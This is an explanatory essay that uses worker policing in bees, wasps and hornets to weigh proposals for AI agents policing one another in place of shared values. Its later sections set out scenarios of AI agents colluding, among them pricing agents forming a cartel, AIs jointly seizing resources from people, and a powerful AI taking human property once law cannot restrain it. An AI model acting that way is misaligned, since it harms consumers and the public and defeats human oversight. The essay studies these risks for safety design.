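# Mutual policing among AI agents as a substitute for shared values

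## What mutual policing is and what it would replace

Mutual policing is an arrangement in which the members of a group detect and suppress one another's selfish acts without a separate authority. Biologists have studied it most closely in insects. Hammond and Keller, in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004), call the insect colony the best example of it in nature. In many species of ants, bees and wasps, workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid, or attack the workers that lay them, a behavior called worker policing.

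Mutual policing matters for artificial intelligence because companies now run many AI programs side by side, and those programs do not always pursue the same goals. Developers could try to give them all the same values, or accept that their goals differ and rely on the programs to watch and restrain one another. It is not yet known how far such restraint can replace shared values. Insects are a sensible place to begin because biologists have been measuring mutual policing among them since the 1980s.

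### Eggs in a honeybee colony

A honeybee colony has one queen, tens of thousands of workers who are her daughters, and a few hundred males called drones. In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, who therefore have no father. In honeybees, a female larva's diet determines whether she becomes a queen or a worker. Workers cannot mate, but they keep functional ovaries, so they can produce sons but not daughters.

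This sets the workers and the queen at odds over whose sons the colony rears. A worker shares more genes with her own sons than with the queen's sons, who are her brothers, while the queen shares more with her own sons than with the workers' sons, who are her grandsons. Natural selection therefore favours workers that lay and queens that stop them. Biologists use words like "selfish" and "conflict" as shorthand for these opposed pressures, without implying that bees have human motives. A worker's interest in the sons of *other* workers is less obvious, and depends on relatedness, the measure of how far two individuals share genes.

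*Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), by Francis Ratnieks and Visscher, described the first experiments to show that honeybee workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. The workers eat these eggs within hours, according to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004). Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers, biologists who did much of the later work, put the loss of worker-laid eggs at 98% for the honeybee and the common wasp in a 2005 article summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *Bug Cops*.

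A separate calculation gives nearly the same result. *When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) starts from two figures: workers lay about 7% of a honeybee colony's male eggs, but only about 0.1% of its adult males are workers' sons. Of 1,000 male eggs, 70 would come from workers and 930 from the queen. If all of the queen's eggs survived to adulthood, only about one worker's son would too, so 69 of the 70 worker-laid eggs, or close to 99%, would have been lost.

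Honeybee workers remove eggs laid by other workers because of who laid them, and most of those eggs are viable. One group of researchers suggested that the workers were only clearing out dead eggs, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this in their review *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008). They point out that workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, and that colonies that have lost their queen typically rear a large batch of males from workers' eggs.

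Laying also reduces colony efficiency, meaning how much the colony produces overall, because a worker that lays usually does little other work. The loss grows as more workers lay. In a honeybee colony with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand tries to lay, or at most about 35 bees in a colony of 35,000.

### AI agents and swarms

An AI agent is a program that plans and takes actions to pursue a goal someone has given it, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, which interprets the task and operates tools such as a web browser or a code editor. This is roughly the definition in Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government of what happens when agents from different organisations interact.

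A swarm is a group of many agents that work on related tasks at the same time and can communicate. Google already uses the term as a product name. The documentation for its *Swarm* command describes named agents that split a programming task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Building a swarm does not require a large company. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial for hobbyists and developers, includes a training example that costs about $50 in computing.

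Agents can come to have conflicting goals for several reasons. Most obviously, they may serve different users. A purchasing agent is supposed to seek a lower price than the supplier's agent does, even if both run on the same underlying model. Instructions can also create conflict within a single firm. If one agent is told to finish a project quickly and another to keep the computing bill down, they will compete for the same machines. Instructions also leave gaps, which an agent may fill in ways its user never intended. Finally, different companies train their models differently, and Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, expect any shared digital environment to contain some agents that have gone rogue and some that nobody tried to make well-behaved.

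Many problems among agents involve no conflict of goals. Gradient Institute recounts a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and a second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed, and the whole group tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there had never been one. Mutual policing is a remedy for selfish acts, but no agent here was cheating the others, and agents that share a mistake are poorly placed to catch it in one another.

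### Free-riding in a four-player game

Economists use the public goods game to study the temptation to be selfish. Four players each start with 10 tokens. Each decides how many to put into a common pot without knowing what the others will do. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed.

If everybody contributes everything, the pot of 40 tokens doubles to 80, and each player leaves with 20. If nobody contributes, each leaves with the original 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 30 doubles to 60, and each player gets 15. The one who contributed nothing also keeps the original 10, and so leaves with 25.

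| Players who contribute all 10 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – | 80 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

Free-riding means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing. The table shows why it is hard to resist. Each token put in the pot becomes two, but split four ways, that returns only half a token to the player who contributed it. A player who keeps all 10 tokens instead of contributing them therefore gains 5, whatever the other three do. If all four keep their tokens, each ends up with 10, when they could have had 20 by all contributing. A laying worker has a similar incentive, since she gains from her own eggs while the whole colony bears the loss of her labour.

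Sanctions can make free-riding unprofitable. A sanction is a cost that one agent imposes on another for breaking a rule, and refusing to deal with the offender counts as one. Suppose any player, after seeing who contributed, can spend 1 token to take 3 away from another. One sanction leaves a lone free-rider with 22 tokens, still more than the 20 that contributing would have brought, but two sanctions leave only 19. If the players expect two sanctions, all four contribute and nobody has to spend anything on sanctions. If the sanctions have to be carried out, the two players who impose them end with 14 tokens each, while the contributor who left the job to them ends with 15, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

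Egg-eating differs slightly from a fine. A worker whose egg is eaten loses what the offence would have brought her, but she suffers no added penalty and can lay another egg. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reserve "punishment" for acts that deter the offender from repeating the offence, and use "policing" more broadly for behaviour that targets offenders whether or not it changes what they do next.

### Peers and authorities

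The players in the game sanctioned one another, but they might have left enforcement to a third party, as people often do. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) gives the police force as the standard human example, and notes that enforcers strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to take resources from the people they protect and give nothing back. Peer punishment can fail too, as it did in an experiment reported in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), where groups of people in which everyone could punish everyone did not overcome free-riding. Groups whose members could voluntarily transfer their power to punish to others kept cooperation going.

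Insects have something like both mutual policing and enforcement by a central authority. *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks, 2005) reports that in eight filmed colonies, 91% of worker-laid eggs disappeared within 16 hours, while 96% of the queen's eggs went unharmed. The queen ate about half of the destroyed eggs and the workers ate the rest. The queen is not a neutral enforcer, because the eggs she protects are her own. These colonies had only 37 to 184 workers. Honeybee colonies can have 50,000, and their queens do not police because, according to the study, one individual cannot control so many.

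A scheme for policing AI agents can divide the work between peers and an authority, because someone has to write the rule, someone has to notice a breach and someone has to impose the cost. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) proposes that agents report on one another as an alternative to outside surveillance. If those reports go to a human operator who shuts the offender down, peers do the detecting and an authority does the sanctioning. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares ways of writing a constitution, a set of written principles that tells AI agents how to act, for groups of agents playing games that include the public goods game. An optimising program outside the group arrived at a rule that each agent should spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum, so the agents did the punishing but had not chosen the rule. Mutual policing in the strict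 sense requires peers to both detect and suppress breaches, regardless of who wrote the rule.

The need for mutual policing depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect and stop any of them, so policing among the agents is at most a supplement. Gradient Institute contrasts this with federated systems, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and with open environments such as the public internet, where no central body governs. Mutual policing is needed most in open environments, because there may be no authority to call on.

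### Enforcement and shared values

Agents share values when they want the same outcomes as ends in themselves, so they would cooperate even without enforcement. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and much of the research on it aims to produce something like shared values, one model at a time.

Bariach and Law use a parable to show how enforcement differs from shared values. A hundred fishing boats set out and hear over the radio that whales are near. Ninety turn back, some because their captains cannot bear to hurt the animals and others because their captains fear a fine. That morning, nobody can tell the two kinds of captain apart. But if the fine were abolished, or the captains believed that nobody would check, only those who care about the whales would still turn back.

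The ten boats that carry on come home with a catch, while the captains who turned back have empty holds, and some of them may carry on next time. This is the problem with relying on values alone when not everybody holds them. Bariach and Law call training well-behaved agents essential, but they argue that the conditions and incentives under which agents meet deserve equally serious investment.

Biologists make a similar distinction between voluntary altruism, which natural selection would favour without any coercion, and enforced altruism, which it favours only because the group would suppress selfish behaviour. Honeybees show both. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that kinship alone would lead most workers to help, and that policing explains the extreme degree to which they do. Bees therefore cooperate partly because they are related, and any argument from bees to AI agents with unrelated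 goals has to allow for that.

### Cooperation among agents and benefit to people

Even if mutual policing stops a population of agents from cheating one another, people may be no better off, because agents can cooperate in ways that don't benefit people.

Mutual policing can harm the public, as it does in a cartel. Gradient Institute describes two companies' agents setting prices. One raises its price by a dollar, the other matches the rise instead of undercutting it, and both keep raising prices. The companies gain at their customers' expense, although the agents exchange no messages and nobody has told them to collude. *Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that this could happen on a larger scale if norms that agents develop among themselves harden into an "AI cartel" that limits consumer choice. In a cartel, the free-rider is the seller who cuts prices, and punishing that seller harms the public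 by keeping prices high.

The four-player game can show this if the tokens that double the pot come from a fifth person who is not playing. Every figure in the table and the effect of the sanctions stay the same. The outsider loses 40 tokens when all four players contribute and 30 when one free-rides, so the outsider would do best if the players never learned to cooperate.

A bee colony has no counterpart to that fifth person. Biologists judge its policing by what it does for the colony and its bees' genes, because the colony works for nobody else. Evidence from insects can therefore help show whether policing makes agents cooperate. Whether the cooperation serves people depends on which rules the agents enforce and whose interests those rules protect.

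## The argument for enforcement in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson put forward an early version of the proposal to rely on enforcement in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), before the AI agents that would do the enforcing existed. He wrote it after a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. Others have since reached similar conclusions through different arguments, though they disagree about who would enforce the rules and how much would still depend on values.

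### Law among strangers

Hanson compares living alongside robots to moving abroad. Emigrants would look for people to trade with and for protection from theft and violence, and hardly any would choose a country by reading surveys of its citizens' values.

Hanson's argument has three premises. First, people need safety from robots and the chance to trade with them. Second, a law that people and robots both accept can provide these even if the two sides want different things. Third, a robot that gets what it wants mainly through voluntary exchange poses little danger, whatever it wants. Hanson concludes that people should put their effort into good law and tolerate a wide range of values among robots that obey it.

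Hanson argues that once robots far surpass people, people will have few skills to sell and will resemble retirees living abroad on their savings. They will mainly need robots to respect their property. Hanson is hopeful that robots will do so if the law that keeps the peace among robots also protects people. A robot that robbed a person would then break a rule that other robots depend on. People would be too weak to enforce that rule, so Hanson's long-run argument seems to require robots to police one another, although he does not put it that way.

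In a related *Virginia Law Review* article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that current law traps people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI with property and enforceable contracts would have something to lose in a conflict.

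Law would still give people less than shared values could. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Hanson that it hardly matters whether two strangers enjoy the same things, since each pursues their own enjoyment. But an AI that wanted people to enjoy themselves would do far more for them than a trading partner would. Hanson's case therefore depends on good law being easier to achieve than such an AI.

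### Societies without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that there is a single set of human values for AIs to share. They argue that disagreements about values persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Any objective that developers write down will also leave out part of what people want. Yet diverse societies mostly hold together, because conventions, norms and institutions let people manage conflicts without resolving the disagreements behind them. For example, opposing parties in a legislature can pass laws as long as they all follow its procedures.

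The authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, conclude from this that developers should worry less about perfecting each agent's values and put more effort into monitoring, sanctions and spreading authority among many bodies, so that no agent or alliance can dominate the rest. They expect some agents to seek power, as some people do, and want institutions that can withstand it.

The evidence for this argument comes from human societies, whose members are roughly equal in ability and need one another. It shows that enforcement can work without agreement on values, but not whether it can work between parties of very unequal power.

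### Rivals and coalitions

The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) wants AIs themselves to do most of the enforcing. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, he argues that cheating is inevitable and that only competition under fair rules has ever kept it in check. His examples are markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He reasons that if people cannot supervise AIs far more intelligent than themselves, they should set those AIs to watch one another.

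Brin argues that the most powerful AIs must be separate individuals, because parts of a single system have no reason to be rivals. He says they must also gain from exposing one another's faults, perhaps by receiving extra memory or processing power. Under his proposal, AIs that grow while behaving well could earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities that can compete fairly. Without some such limit on growth, rewards of computing power could make the best enforcers too strong for anyone else to check.

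In a WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin adds that each AI should have a "Soul Kernel" that would prove its identity, much as a driver's licence does. Sanctions depend on something like this, because a bad reputation does little to deter an agent that can discard its name and start again.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety puts more weight on alliances than on rivalry. He argues that giving each AI a good goal does not determine what a group of AIs will do. Their goals may conflict, and even agents with the same goal can produce a result none of them wants, as when fishers who all want the fish to last still take too many. Laws do little good if nobody enforces them. But human groups have often stopped would-be tyrants by banding together, an arrangement the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a reverse dominance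 hierarchy. Hendrycks infers that people should help AIs with differing goals form a similar coalition, which he calls an AI Leviathan.

The coalition fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. For example, nine equally strong agents cannot restrain a tenth that is ten times as strong as each of them. Hendrycks thinks this is a real possibility because wealth and power often end up in very few hands.

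The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people escape constant strife by giving up some freedom to a sovereign. Bariach and Law also begin from Hobbes, warning that AI agents could enter a "digital state of nature", in which a well-behaved agent has little assurance about how others will act. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks a single sovereign is less likely than a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets.

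### Checks designed into a system

All these schemes fail if the AIs conspire. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that developers can prevent this, even among systems far more capable than people. He reasons that conspiracy becomes harder as the participants become more numerous, more varied and more opposed in their roles, and that developers control all three features. Developers also have a reason besides safety to build groups this way, because varied systems that criticise one another give better answers. He concludes that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even if they trust none of its members.

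| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few participants | There are many participants |
| It can succeed without everyone | A single defector can ruin it |
| Participants have similar histories and goals | Participants have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any participant can communicate with any other | Information flows through limited channels |
| Participants make repeated decisions that others can observe | Participants make one-off decisions that others can barely observe |
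| All participants know these circumstances | Participants lack that knowledge |

Some invented figures show how the conditions interact. Suppose one informer is enough to ruin a plot and each participant has a 95% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, a plot between two survives about 90% of the time, but a plot among 20 survives only about 36% of the time. If the 20 are copies of one model and all decide alike, the plot survives 95% of the time, so adding more agents helps little unless they differ.

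Limiting communication may not be enough either. The pricing agents described earlier needed no messages, because each could see the other's price and respond to it repeatedly, which is one of the conditions Drexler expects to help collusion.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument with comments from 2025, Drexler describes how an organisation might use such systems. Some models would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out, and separate systems would monitor the work and report to people. This design suits a company that controls the whole system. On the public internet, nobody can decide which agents may communicate or ensure that they differ, so Drexler's argument is weakest for open environments, which most need mutual policing.

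### Why AIs might side with one another

Hendrycks himself gives one of the main reasons to expect AIs to bargain with one another at people's expense. Agents return favours when they expect to gain from future dealings, and AIs far more capable than people could gain much from other AIs but very little from people. He points out that humans seldom cooperate with ravens, for much the same reason. AIs will also resemble one another more than they resemble people, so any tendency to favour their own kind would work against people. A bond like the relatedness of bees could unite the AIs that enforce the rules with the AIs that break them.

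Giving AIs different goals would not by itself stop them from conspiring. Suppose two AIs want control of the same resources for unrelated purposes. Each values its own control at 100 and control by people or the other AI at 0. If they seize the resources together and toss a coin for them, each can expect 50, which is better than leaving people in charge. This incentive disappears only if their goals are directly opposed, so that each values the other's victory at -100 and the coin toss has an expected value of zero.

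Rewards of the kind Brin proposes could make an AI better off exposing the plot than joining it. An AI that expects 50 from joining would do better to expose the plot for a reward of 60. If 20 AIs have an equal chance of winning the resources, each expects only 5, and a reward of 6 is enough. But the AIs must believe that people will still be able to provide the reward after the plot is exposed, and the reward must be larger if the resources are worth more.

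Hendrycks's answer is to keep the coalition dependent on people. He compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic material they produce. Developers might design AIs that cannot function properly unless people are doing well. Hendrycks expects competition among AIs to erode this dependence eventually, and offers it as a short-term measure. He still thinks it plausible that several AIs with differing goals would be less dangerous than one powerful AI, which is a much weaker claim than that mutual policing would keep people safe.

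### When the law cannot hold the strong

Hanson concedes in his original post that newcomers to a country might vote to overturn its laws, or revolt if they were very unhappy. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another LessWrong post, examines when a powerful AI would gain from taking a person's property. At first glance, the AI would gain if the property's value to it, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the person might produce with it. Imagine land that is worth 100 to an AI, on which a person could produce goods worth 20. The AI gains from stealing the land unless the theft costs it at least 80. If the AI finds a use for the land worth 1,000, the cost must rise to 980 to deter theft.

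The post casts some doubt on its writer's earlier expectation that law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people. *Let's Not Kill All the Lawyers* gives Hanson's reasons for optimism. Some people today are many times more powerful than others, yet they keep to the law because they fear what would follow if they broke the peace. Hanson sees no more reason for robots to exterminate people than for people to exterminate retirees, provided the robots gain power gradually and respect the law at each step.

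The comparison with retirees is only partly reassuring. Most workers expect to retire one day, and many have retired parents, so they have a personal stake in how society treats the old. An AI will never become human. Hanson also assumes a gradual change, and an AI that gained a sudden advantage might not need the existing law.

A commenter on Hanson's 2009 post agreed that shared law matters most, but objected that the law must also be able to stop anyone from centralising power. Leibo and colleagues face a similar problem with AIs strong enough to manipulate or ignore the people and institutions that give them feedback. They call for decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when an AI tries to manipulate them, but do not explain how to build them. None of the proposals shows how enforcement would still work once an offender or group of offenders can defeat everyone else.

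### Why an enforcer would enforce

Another reader of Hanson's post asked why developers who can build robots to value obeying the law should not also give them other values, such as non-violence. If developers cannot instil values reliably, they cannot count on obedience either. The problem is greater for mutual policing, because each agent must obey the rules and also make the effort to stop others from breaking them. If an agent does this only because its developers trained it to care, the scheme still relies on shared values.

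Agents could also enforce or obey rules out of self-interest. Brin would pay the enforcers, and Hanson's robots would fear what would happen if peace broke down. Leibo and colleagues observe that people obey laws they dislike because they accept the procedure as legitimate, fear force, benefit from the system or follow established practice. Respect for a procedure is arguably a value, but people who want quite different outcomes can share it.

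Even if agents still need some values, enforcing a short list of rules may be less demanding than caring about everything people care about. Drexler accepts this kind of compromise, since his scheme builds on whatever imperfect alignment developers achieve in individual systems, and he calls further progress in alignment extraordinarily important. Hendrycks would combine the coalition with an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks an agent's harmful actions even when nobody is watching. Leibo and colleagues would have the companies that supply the underlying models maintain basic safeguards. Hanson comes closest to proposing a full substitute for shared values, while the others mostly want enforcement to make up for values that are imperfect or disputed.

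### What the proposal needs

These arguments imply five conditions, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

1. Agents need a motive to police. In the four-player game, imposing a sanction pays only if it brings the enforcer more than the 1 token it costs. Researchers can test whether agents police at their own expense, and whether they stop when the benefit disappears.

2. Agents must detect violations often enough to make them unprofitable. A free-rider in that game gains 5 tokens, and two sanctions take away 6, so free-riding stops paying only if the chance of getting caught exceeds five in six. The useful measurements are how many violations other agents catch, especially when the offender tries to hide them, and how often they accuse the innocent.

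3. Sanctions must work. They have to cost the offender more than the violation brings in, or cancel the gain, as egg-eating does. If they work, violations should become rarer when sanctions begin and more common when sanctions stop. An agent that can escape by changing its identity would be evidence that they do not.

4. Policing must resist collusion and abuse. Enforcers should not be able to do better by protecting offenders, or by punishing rivals and agents that follow the rules. A price-fixing cartel can have eager, watchful and effective enforcers, so people outside the group have the most at stake in this condition. Tests should make collusion profitable and see whether agents still report it, and whether they report harm to people as readily as harm to one another.

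5. Enforcement must last. When violations become rare, second-order free-riders seem to lose nothing by their inaction. The arrangement is evolutionarily stable only if a few of them cannot displace the agents that police. Long experiments could show whether enforcement continues after violations have almost disappeared, and whether it survives the arrival of agents that obey the rules but never enforce them.

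## When policing benefits the one who polices

A worker that eats another worker's egg gains no offspring of her own. Biologists have two main explanations for why natural selection still favours this behaviour. Under the relatedness hypothesis, the worker benefits because she shares more genes with the queen's sons than with other workers' sons. Under the efficiency hypothesis, she benefits because a colony rears more young when its workers work instead of laying eggs. Only the first explanation depends on how many males the queen has mated with, so biologists can test the two by comparing species.

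### Hamilton's rule

Both hypotheses build on work that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. A gene can spread by helping its bearer reproduce. Hamilton showed that it can also spread by making its bearer help relatives, because relatives often carry copies of the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a costly act of help if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is the relatedness between them.

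A worker usually affects which young the colony rears. To apply the rule to a behaviour, we multiply the number of each kind of young reared by the worker's relatedness to that kind, then add the results. Natural selection favours the behaviour with the larger total. Relatedness here is the chance that a gene picked at random from the worker is also in the young insect through common descent.

A worker passes each of her genes to half of her eggs, so her relatedness to her own son is 1/2. Half of her genes came from her mother, the queen, who passes each of them to half of her sons. The other half came from her father, who contributes nothing to her brothers, because males have no father. Her relatedness to a brother is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. A worker who gives up one son must help the queen rear more than two extra sons to pass on more of her genes.

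### The number of fathers

A worker's relatedness to another worker's son depends on whether the two workers have the same father. A father has only one set of genes, because he came from an unfertilised egg, and he passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 3/4. A sister passes half of her genes to her son, so a worker's relatedness to a full sister's son is 3/8. Workers with different fathers share only half of what they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 1/4, and their relatedness to one another's sons is 1/8.

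If the queen has mated with k males who father equal numbers of workers, 1/k of a worker's nestmates are full sisters. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is then

(1/k × 3/8) + (1 − 1/k) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

A worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4k), where k is the number of males the queen has mated with. This is 0.375 for one mate, 0.25 for two and 0.15 for ten. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is always 0.25, so the two are equal when the queen has had two mates. If she has had only one, a worker's genes do better when the colony rears other workers' sons, but with more than two they do better when it rears the queen's.

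A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, however many times the queen has mated. Natural selection can therefore favour a worker that lays her own eggs and eats everyone else's, so this kind of policing does not require the workers who police to refrain from laying eggs themselves.

Some males father more workers than others, so biologists use an effective number of mates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the fathers' shares. If a queen mates with three males who father 80%, 10% and 10% of her workers, the effective number is only about 1.5. A worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is then about 0.29, and on relatedness alone she should still leave other workers' eggs in place.

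*Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to Starr, who made it in words in 1984. Woyciechowski and Lomnicki confirmed the threshold in 1987 by calculating how genes that affect workers' behaviour would spread. In 1988 Ratnieks did the same for a gene that makes workers police, and added the effect of policing on the colony's output. The honeybee was an obvious species to test first because its queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and the 1989 experiments showed the policing that the theory predicted.

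### The cost of laying to the colony

Ratnieks's 1988 model also implied that policing can pay when the queen has mated only once, provided that it raises the colony's output.

 

Hammond and Keller point out that laying workers, besides neglecting other work, can together produce more male larvae than the colony can rear. The workers may also replace the queen's female eggs with their own male eggs if they cannot tell which of her eggs are female.

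For example, suppose a colony rears 100 new queens and 100 males, and that without policing 20 of the males are workers' sons. If the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to the new queens, 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.375 to other workers' sons. Multiplying the number in each group by the worker's relatedness to it gives 75 + 20 + 7.5, or 102.5. If policing replaces the 20 workers' sons with queen's sons, the total falls to 100. Natural selection therefore favours policing only if it raises the colony's output by more than 2.5%. A 5% rise would be enough, because it would bring the total to 105.

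| Queen's mates | Relatedness to new queens | Relatedness to another worker's son | Total without policing | Total with policing | Policing pays if output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 102.5 | 100 | rises by more than 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75 | 75 | rises at all |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 65.8 | 66.7 | falls by less than about 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 53 | 55 | falls by less than about 3.6% |

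The two hypotheses are thus parts of one calculation. The number of mates determines how much policing must raise output to be favored, or how much it can lower output and still be favored.

Visscher judged that a honeybee colony loses little from a laying worker compared with what the worker gains, and that this loss is unlikely to stop her from laying. It could still give her nestmates a reason to eat her egg, because they share the loss and gain much less from her son than she does.

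Foster and Ratnieks (2001), in *The effect of sex-allocation biasing on the evolution of worker policing*, offer a third explanation for policing when the queen has mated once. A worker in such a colony is three times as related to new queens as to brothers, so she gains if the colony rears fewer males. Eating males while they are still eggs wastes few resources, because the colony has not yet fed them.

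### Comparisons across species

If relatedness alone determined who produces the males, workers would produce them in species whose queens mate once, and queens would produce them in species whose queens mate many times. Hammond and Keller tested this with 50 species: 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. They used only species for which DNA showed who had produced the males, and only colonies with a queen. Closely related species often share traits inherited from a common ancestor, so the researchers compared branches of the family tree instead of treating each species as separate evidence.

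Workers produced less than 10% of the males in 72% of the species, and more than half in only 10%. The relatedness hypothesis predicts that workers' share of the males rises as relatedness increasingly favours their sons. The observed trend was slightly in the opposite direction (slope = −2.14), but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Relatedness favoured workers' sons over the queen's in 43 of the species, yet workers produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of these. Colony size made no clear difference either, which is evidence against the idea that queens generally use force to stop workers from laying, since that should be harder in a large colony.

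Wenseleers and Ratnieks reached the opposite conclusion in the *American Naturalist* in 2006. They analysed more than 100 species and also took the species' family tree into account. According to the summary in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* (Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues, 2011), policing was more common, and workers' sons rarer, where workers were less related to one another.

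The size and make-up of the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. Relatedness favored the queen in only seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species. When they treated relatedness as a yes-or-no variable, the species' family tree yielded just three independent comparisons. They calculated that their main tests had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect of relatedness. The chance of detecting a medium effect was only a little above 60%, and only in the version that included variation within species, so they could have missed a real but moderate effect.

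The two studies also measured different things. Hammond and Keller looked at who produced the males, while Wenseleers and Ratnieks looked at policing as well. A queen may produce all the males because workers eat one another's eggs, or because workers hardly lay any. Olejarz and colleagues put the share of singly mated species with known worker policing at about 20%, far below the 70% in which Hammond and Keller found few workers' sons. Many colonies therefore seem to have few workers' sons for reasons other than egg-eating. But the difference in measures cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because Wenseleers and Ratnieks also found that the parentage of males was linked to relatedness.

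The main claims of both studies can be true. Biologists have found worker policing in every multiply mated species they have examined, which fits the view that low relatedness among workers makes policing more likely. They have also found it in a fifth of singly mated species, which suggests that low relatedness is not necessary. Hammond and Keller rejected relatedness only as the general explanation, and allowed that it may work together with the harm that workers' egg-laying does to the colony.

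Olejarz and colleagues complain that biologists treat this evidence unevenly, counting policing in multiply mated species as support for the relatedness argument but attributing it to efficiency in singly mated ones. The complaint is fair but limited. A theory that allows either outcome under single mating gets no support from either. A multiply mated species in which workers freely reared one another's sons would be harder to reconcile with the theory, but nobody has yet reported one.

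### Wasps, hornets and Cape honeybees

Wasps allow a closer comparison, because species with similar colonies differ in how often their queens mate. *Inclusive fitness theory* (Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster, 2001) describes an experiment on the common wasp in which researchers placed 120 worker-laid eggs and 120 queen-laid eggs in colonies that had a queen. After an hour, 4 worker-laid and 106 queen-laid eggs remained, and after 16 hours, 0 and 80. Yet the effective number of mates in this species is about 1.9, which makes a worker's relatedness to another worker's son about 0.257, slightly more than the 0.25 for a queen's son. Relatedness gives these workers almost no reason to favor either kind of egg, so it cannot by itself explain why they destroyed every worker-laid egg.

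The European hornet is a clearer exception. Its queens have an effective mate number of only 1.1, but in the same kind of test, 1 of 79 worker-laid eggs survived 16 hours, compared with 46 of 72 queen-laid eggs. The related wasp genus *Dolichovespula* has similar mating habits and colonies, but its workers produce many sons. Ratnieks and colleagues said they did not know why the two differ.

Hornets without a queen reversed their behaviour, leaving 36 of 44 worker-laid eggs in place but only 20 of 41 queen-laid eggs. The researchers suggested that because hornet colonies do not replace a dead queen with one of her daughters, a queen-laid egg in a queenless colony can only come from an unrelated intruder. If so, the workers were still removing the eggs less closely related to them. The researchers proposed this after seeing the result, which makes it weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

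Relatedness theory also predicts that where the queen has mated once, workers may gain by killing her late in the season, when the colony will soon die anyway, and rearing their own sons. On average, about 50% of *Dolichovespula* colonies had lost their queen by the time they reared males and new queens, compared with 3% in *Vespula* (the genus of the common wasp), whose queens mate more often. The hornet, at 14%, was again closer to *Vespula*, so species with the same relatedness can differ a good deal in how they treat both workers' eggs and the queen.

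Comparing colonies of a single species avoids most of the differences between species. In the Saxon wasp, some queens mate once and others several times. Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that workers policed only where the queen had mated more than once, but they studied just nine colonies. Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 colonies in Denmark, 11 of which still had a queen, and found no link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. Workers had produced almost 99% of the males in the small cells of one colony whose queen had an effective 2.8 mates, and none in another colony whose queen had mated once.

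The age of the nest and the place where the males grew up explained the pattern better. Workers' sons made up 57% of the males in small cells but only 10% of those in large cells. The waxy chemicals on the workers' bodies, which insects use to recognise one another, did not vary more in colonies with lower relatedness. The workers therefore probably could not tell how often their mother had mated, and so could not adjust their behaviour to their relatedness.

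Hammond, Bruford and Bourke (2003), in *Male parentage does not vary with colony kin structure*, reported a similar result for an ant whose colonies have several queens. Their model also accounts for some colonies rearing mostly males and others mostly new queens. When that division varies with relatedness, the standard predictions about policing change.

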